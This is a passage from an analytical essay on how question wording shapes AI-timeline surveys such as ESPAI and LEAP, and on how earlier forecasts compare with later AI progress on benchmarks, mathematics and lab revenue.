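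Whether the merged date means anything depends on what respondents had in mind. If they hold vague views and each wording picks out part of a range, the middle of the pooled answers is a sensible summary. If one question measures their views better than the other, pooling the two makes the estimate worse. If the questions create the views, the merged date depends on which questions the survey asks. Adding the survey's 19-year extrapolation from progress in respondents' own fields as a third, equally weighted part would make the merged date earlier still, and the data don't show whether it should be included.

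A rough fit to the dates people typed in 2023 puts the pooled median for a 50% chance at about 35 years. About three-quarters of the people who answered about tasks gave an earlier date, and about seven in ten of those who answered about occupations gave a later one. The pooled median therefore doesn't represent the typical opinion of either group. Adamczewski says the separate results should stay available and urges writers to quote two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of one year. That advice is good whether or not the results are pooled.

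### The panel's scenario question

Wording can also cause problems when survey answers are described. In its first survey, LEAP gave its forecasters descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked them "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

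Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected to the scenarios. In the slow one, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected less progress than that could only choose "slow". Making this the slowest option might also have nudged people towards faster forecasts. Six days later, Bouchard also objected that a share of panelists is not a probability.

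Bouchard compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. If the scoring penalizes the size of the error, a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely does best to answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely does best to answer 0%. If it penalizes the square of the error, their best answers are 51% and 49%. Few survey respondents will work this out.

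AI progress is harder than a volcano because the panel could split. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who will choose it if it isn't. Then the share to expect is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The answer equals p only if the panel is unanimous and right, with a = 100% and b = 0%. If a is 70% and b is 15%, an answer of 23% implies that p is about 15%. If b is 5% instead, the same answer implies that p is about 28%. So the published figure could reflect a range of beliefs, even before allowing for people who skimmed the question and typed their own probability.

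Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied under Bouchard's post that it should have included the words "best matching". Murphy defended treating the answers as probabilities, arguing that asking what a group will later say makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. Murphy also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, the opposite of Bouchard's view. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if the scenarios had a strong effect, the answers should be inconsistent with those to other questions in the survey. Such a mismatch would be useful evidence, but Bouchard's reply seems right. If Grace's team had only asked about HLMI, they could not have told from the answers that a question about occupations would produce a forecast 69 years later.

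By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the text but kept the number. It now reports that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. The correction can't show which question each respondent thought they were answering. The three accounts leave out the possibility that respondents had clear, stable opinions but produced muddled results because they read the same words differently.

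### Forecasts that have come due

The most direct way to find out which wording gives better forecasts is to wait and compare them with what happens. Neither HLMI nor FAOL has arrived, but the ESPAI also asks about narrower milestones. The 2023 survey included 39, and respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being reached within ten years.

Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected slow progress in mathematics, with AI writing a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. In the fourth edition of the ESPAI, run in December 2024 and now published, the median estimate among more than 1,000 researchers was that in about 2054 AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost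 everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Whether the milestone has been met depends on how much human help it allows. LEAP's version counted AI that substantially helped with a solution, and the fluid-flow result easily meets that. A strict reading of the ESPAI milestone requires AI to get from the problem to the proof with no further human input. If the fluid-flow result fails that test because people steered the work, and unaided AI doesn't succeed until 2031, the wait from the survey would be about seven years instead of the forecast thirty. The forecast misses badly on either reading.

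The format with earlier dates almost certainly came closer, but its forecast was still poor. The 2054 figure combines both formats. If they differed here by the same proportions as for HLMI, people who typed dates would have given a midpoint of about 2046, and people who typed probabilities about 2067. Gamma curves of shape 2 with those midpoints give a 1.2% and a 0.3% chance of success within two years. Both groups would therefore have thought such early success next to impossible, although it favours the typed dates by about four to one.

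The evidence from older forecasts is less one-sided. Ten years have passed since the 2016 survey, so its "within 10 years" answers can now be checked. For writing a good high-school history essay, the answers given as dates implied an even chance within 7 years, while the answers given as probabilities implied a 25% chance within 10. Chatbots were writing such essays by 2023, which clearly favors the date answers. For folding laundry, the date answers implied an even chance by about 2022, but in October 2023 researchers still expected it to be some years away. The probability answers had implied a later date, with a 55% chance by 2026.

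The whole list shows a similar pattern, with 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace's team carried over from 2016 getting later dates in 2023 than in the original survey. Anyone who had used these revisions to compare the question formats in 2023 would probably have concluded that the format producing later dates was better. Some of the shift may not be real, because the team kept tasks on the list even if they thought AI had already done them, and respondents might not have noticed or might have read the tasks more strictly. Still, which format looks better depends heavily on when one checks, because when AI moves faster than nearly everyone expected, the forecasts with the earliest dates are the most accurate, whichever question produced them.

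Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts about the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

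Todd has been arguing since early 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so a finding that progress beat expectations suits that argument. But Todd's own forecasts also fare poorly in the comparison, including a 7% chance of a Millennium-type solution by December 2027. Todd rates *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of very rapid progress, as among the most accurate forecasts, with events running at 70% to 90% of its pace. This comparison has a wording problem, because *AI 2027* describes the single most likely course of events, not the median, and in a skewed forecast the most likely year comes before the median year. For the invented respondent Ben, the most likely year for HLMI is 12 years away and the median is 20 years away.

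### From milestones to full automation

Accuracy about the next year or two turns out to say little about who is right on HLMI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at 421 people who had made forecasts for the end of 2025 on the website AI Digest. The survey defined HLMI in the ESPAI's words, and half of the forecasters expected it by 2030. Their median forecasts for AI test scores were good:

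| Test | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were much further off on the leading labs' revenue, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could be due to chance.

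Part of the reason is that people can agree about test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away. They disagree mostly about how far a high score carries over to real work, so a year of fast benchmark progress doesn't narrow their disagreement. If milestones can't show which of two people with such different timelines is right, they can hardly show which of two wordings of one question is better. The format that comes closer on Millennium problems may measure researchers' beliefs better, or it may just produce earlier forecasts in a period when earlier forecasts were right.

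FAOL forecasts also depend on which job respondents expect machines to take over last. Computing and mathematics jobs were the largest group they named, and those are the fields where researchers' forecasts have since looked most pessimistic. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, but if respondents took the survey again, they might well expect machines to take over those occupations earlier. That need not bring their forecasts for full automation much closer, because some other job would then be last, and a solved problem in mathematics is very weak evidence about when a machine will be able to do a surgeon's work.
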